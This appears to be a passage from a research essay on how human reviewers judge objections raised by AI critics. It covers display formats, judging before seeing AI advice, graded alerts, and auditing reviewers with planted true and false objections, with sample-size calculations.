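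Voting on each objection still fails if the models share a misconception. In Agarwal's project, more than 80 agents endorsed the claim that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a serious flaw, and ten agents assigned to review the claim all agreed. They had all assumed that a message with valid padding would yield the real encryption key. Another agent, starting afresh, compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. After that, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any security flaw, however many agents agreed on it.

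## Presenting objections and auditing reviewers' responses

Some false alarms will get past any filter, so reviewers still have to recognise them. How well they do this depends partly on what the screen shows them and when. The most detailed evidence comes from the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

### Evidence without a verdict

Participants judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed on the verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant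 was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. So the researchers let the AI decide the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people judge these 280.

They divided participants into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output. These are the results for five of the groups:

| What participants saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
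|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is my calculation from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the group without an assistant, but only 67.3% fits the other two columns.)

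Only search results with selected evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotations were often useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong.

The best display therefore depends on how reliable the AI is. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, the display with reasoning and verdicts would work better than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI was also more accurate than the people it was helping.

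The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, participants had more fact-checking experience and scored 74.1% on the same 280 sentences without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with confidence scores lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. When the AI decided the confident cases and people decided the rest, accuracy over all the sentences was 91.3% with evidence and 89.3% without it in the earlier round, and 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it in the later round.

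We can't tell from these results how often people believe false objections. The AI could err by calling a true sentence false, which resembles a false alarm, or by calling a false sentence true, which resembles a miss. Jain and colleagues don't report the two separately, even in their appendix, so the drop to 45% could come mostly from false sentences that the AI called true.

An objection has to identify the error, so a critic can't hide its verdict completely, but it can present the evidence first. The evidence could be an input that makes a program produce incorrect output, shown with that output, or a quotation from a source that contradicts a factual claim. The main drawback is the extra time. Every form of assistance slowed participants down, and those who saw only search results, or search results with evidence, were among the slowest.

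### Arguments for both sides

A critic could also show the best defence of the answer next to each objection. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested something similar by showing participants two complete outputs, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI's preferred verdict was right. Participants may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next-longest display. The assistant also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

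*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also paired ChatGPT's explanations for and against a claim, to encourage more careful thinking. In Jain and colleagues' summary of the findings, such displays reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. With an AI critic, reviewers would then believe fewer false objections but also reject more true ones. A short reply to each objection might take less time to read than two full arguments, but these experiments didn't test short replies.

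### Judging before reading the critique

Tufano and colleagues advise showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have written their own. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this order with trainee teachers in China, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choices, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the 12 recommendations contained a deliberate error.

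When the recommendation was misleading, teachers who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. An increase from 40% to 56% correct, for example, would be a difference of that size. These teachers were also much less likely to copy the recommendation completely.

When the recommendation was correct, the teachers who judged first did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss of accuracy. If 60% of the teachers who saw a correct recommendation first had answered correctly, the 95% confidence interval would correspond to between 47% and 63% for those who judged first.

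Judging before seeing the AI's results had a clearer drawback among experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of the advice they rejected would have helped. But the radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start were only slightly more accurate, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Judging first did not take longer overall.

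*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* provides weaker support for judging first. It reports that people judged legal cases more accurately before seeing wrong AI advice than after, which shows that the advice did harm but not that people who had already judged would stick to a correct view once they saw the advice.

A critique may influence reviewers more if they read it before the answer, especially since a critique is entirely negative. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products on Amazon. The AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, and negative summaries changed opinions more than positive ones.

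I would ask reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the critic's objections if they know the subject well and the critic is often wrong. If the critic is strong and the reviewers are less expert, this could do more harm by leading them to reject true objections than it prevents by helping them avoid false ones. A company could reduce that harm by asking reviewers to open the evidence for each serious objection before they reject it.

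### Labels for severity and likelihood

Severity labels help reviewers decide what to check first, but there is little evidence that they improve judgment. In the X-ray experiment, Fogliato and colleagues found that seeing the AI's results early had very little influence on critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully. But the radiologists already knew which findings were dangerous, whereas a reviewer may have to rely on the critic to judge severity. A "critical" label could make a false objection more persuasive. Reviewers may also skip true objections labelled minor.

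Other labels could state how likely each objection is to be true. Alarm researchers call systems that do this likelihood alarms. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested them on 44 students who did arithmetic while an alarm system checked 100 containers of a chemical. The students could repair a container but had no way to check whether an alert was correct. Each system gave 68 alerts, about 29 of them true, but sorted them into a different number of levels. The last two columns are my estimates, which assume that students couldn't tell true from false alerts within a level:

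| Alert levels and chance of a real fault | Alerts acted on | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level: 43% | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Two levels: 88% and 29% | 16 of 16 and 12 of 52 | 17 | 11 |
| Three levels: 88%, 50% and 18% | 16 of 16, 12 of 18 and 1 of 34 | 20 | 9 |

Students with the graded alerts made fewer unnecessary repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faults. When the alerts had three levels, students ignored 33 of the 34 alerts rated least likely to be true, although about 6 of those were true. Reviewers who treated objections this way would miss some severe faults, for which the break-even probability can be very low.

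It may be better to remove weak alerts than to label them. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) found that people missed the fewest faults with a single-level alarm that had a stricter threshold, which made 69% of its alarms true. This alarm missed more faults than the systems that graded their alerts, but people acted on nearly all its warnings. The participants couldn't check the alerts, however, whereas a reviewer usually can.

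The case for graded alerts is weaker when people can check whether an alert is correct. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that graded alerts had no advantage over simple alarms when checking took more effort. Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from three alert levels over two in their cockpit experiment.

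A low confidence score doesn't necessarily make people cautious either. On the 280 sentences in the DeepMind experiment, the AI's confidence was never above 62%, not much better than a coin toss. Yet when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its verdict and confidence score did worse than unaided participants. The students in the alarm experiment had practised on 100 containers with feedback, then learned how often each kind of alert was true. Reviewers may need similar practice before they can make good use of a percentage. The percentages also have to be accurate. A company can test this by having experts check whether about 80% of the objections labelled "80% likely" are true.

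### Warnings and bonuses

General warnings are easy to add, but they can't be enough by themselves. Jain and colleagues told all participants with an assistant that it could be wrong and repeated the warning beside its output, but participants still over-relied on several of the displays. Because no group used an assistant without warnings, we don't know whether they reduced over-reliance. A warning that applies equally to every objection doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones are false. A strong warning might make reviewers reject more objections, both valid and false.

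In another version of the experiment, participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. People without an assistant did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on it.

### Planting objections in ordinary work

A company can't assume that a display will work for its own reviewers because it worked in an experiment. It can find out with an audit that mixes cases with known answers into ordinary work, much as the EduPanel researchers planted wrong scores. The audit needs:

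- sound answers with a false objection
- faulty answers with a true objection
- sound and faulty answers with no critique.

The answers without critiques show how reviewers rate similar work unaided and how carefully they read when no critique appears. In an experiment in Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students searched blurred images. Each student used one of three aids, which differed in the errors they made. When the task was described as cancer screening, students whose aid was prone to false alarms frequently rechecked the image after both alarms and all-clear signals. Students with the same aid rechecked much less when the task was described as sorting tissue. An audit should therefore use real work with its usual stakes, since reviewers may behave differently in a practice exercise.

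The audit should also keep reviewers' usual deadlines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that people's estimates moved further towards the AI's advice when they were under time pressure.

For each objection, the company should record whether the reviewer accepted it, how long they spent on it and whether they opened the evidence. It should also record the rating before and after the critique if reviewers judge first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four responses to AI advice, which for a critic become:

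| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True objection | Correct | Under-reliance |
| False objection | Over-reliance | Correct |

The labels "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" here follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI. The company should report the acceptance rates for true and false objections separately, because a combined rate would change with the critic's precision even if reviewers' behavior stayed the same.

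The planted false objections have to resemble the critic's real mistakes. If they are clumsier, reviewers will spot them easily and the audit will make them look better than they are. The best source is probably the critic's own past objections that experts have confirmed to be false. If the company has to write new ones, Yan's procedure is a useful model. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations and Yan revised them. Seven experts then rated how plausible the misleading ones seemed and how closely their language matched the correct ones, and 48 people tried the material in a pilot study. The planted true objections need the same care, since unusually obvious faults would make reviewers seem more attentive than they are.

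Planting too many false objections can change the behaviour the audit is meant to measure. Suppose 60 of every 100 real objections are correct. Adding 10 false ones lowers the precision reviewers see to 55%, while adding 6 true and 4 false ones keeps it at 60%. Reviewers should know that their work includes tests, but not which items are tests.

Finally, the company must remove the planted items from its training data. If 200 answers have a planted false objection and reviewers mark down 30% of them, the audit creates 60 ratings that are too low. If the company needs a rating for one of these answers, another reviewer should rate it without the planted objection. In code review, the system should also withdraw a planted objection before a programmer changes working code because of it.

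### How many planted objections are enough

Suppose that reviewers accept 30 of 100 planted false objections. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval is:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

The true acceptance rate is therefore probably between 21% and 39%. This estimate is precise enough to show that reviewers often accept false objections, but not to detect small improvements. With 400 planted objections, the interval would narrow to between about 26% and 34%.

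The formula assumes that the responses are independent, but responses from the same person tend to be alike. If ten reviewers each judge ten of the objections, and the correlation between one person's responses is 0.1, the 100 responses carry as much information as about 53 independent ones. The interval widens to between 18% and 42%. Spreading the planted objections over many reviewers is better than giving a few people many each.

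An audit of this size can't fairly rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who accepts 3 of 10 false objections could have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

If ten reviewers each read 40 objections a day, and one in 20 is a planted false objection, the company will have 100 responses to planted objections after five days. Tracking changes over time requires more responses. With 100 false objections in each period, a fall in acceptance from 30% to 20% could easily be due to chance. The audit would need about 290 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The company should also wait until the end of a measurement period to give reviewers feedback on planted items, because learning which objections were false may change how they treat the next ones.

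### Telling the distortions apart

The same average rating can hide several problems, but the planted items give each problem a different pattern:

| What the audit finds | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Reviewers accept many false objections and mark down sound answers because of them | Acceptance |
| Reviewers accept fewer and fewer true objections, and get worse at telling them from false ones | Inattention |
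| Reviewers reject false objections but still rate those answers below similar answers without a critique | Unfairly low ratings |
| Reviewers miss more faults when the critic is silent than reviewers who work without a critic | Over-reliance on silence |

More than one pattern can appear at once, so the company should compare results by subject and time of day as well as overall.

Without planted items, careful and careless reviewers can look the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how often radiologists opened an AI's evidence for a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The quarter who opened it least did so 8.3% of the time, and the quarter who opened it most, 44.5%. Both groups agreed with about 81% of the AI's positive findings. The researchers suggest that the first group may have relied on their own judgment instead of the AI, while the second looked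 at its evidence and found reasons to reject some of its errors. In an audit with planted items, reviewers who check the evidence should accept true objections more often than false ones. Those who ignore the critic should respond to both in much the same way, unless they can judge the answer well without it.

To measure changes in ratings, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by how far apart the two were at first:

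weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advised rating − first rating)

If a reviewer gives an answer a 6, the AI suggests a 3, and the reviewer changes the rating to 4.5, the weight is 0.5. The average weight in *Stuck on Suggestions* was 0.51. Many critics don't suggest a rating, so a company may have to measure the change in points instead. It should compare this with how much ratings change when reviewers rate an answer twice without a critique, because people sometimes change their minds anyway.

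Reviewers' own accounts can help explain these results. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, asked participants which information they had used for each decision. But such answers can't replace measurements of behaviour. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that people often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them.

Once the company knows which problem it has, it can randomly assign reviewers to the current display or a new one and compare the results. If acceptance is the problem, it might test objections that present their evidence first, or having reviewers make their own rating first. If inattention is the problem, it might test showing fewer objections. Either way, it should check that reviewers don't start rejecting more true objections. It should also keep a group working without the critic and repeat the comparison as reviewers gain experience,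 since the more practised participants in the DeepMind experiments did better without the full display than with it.
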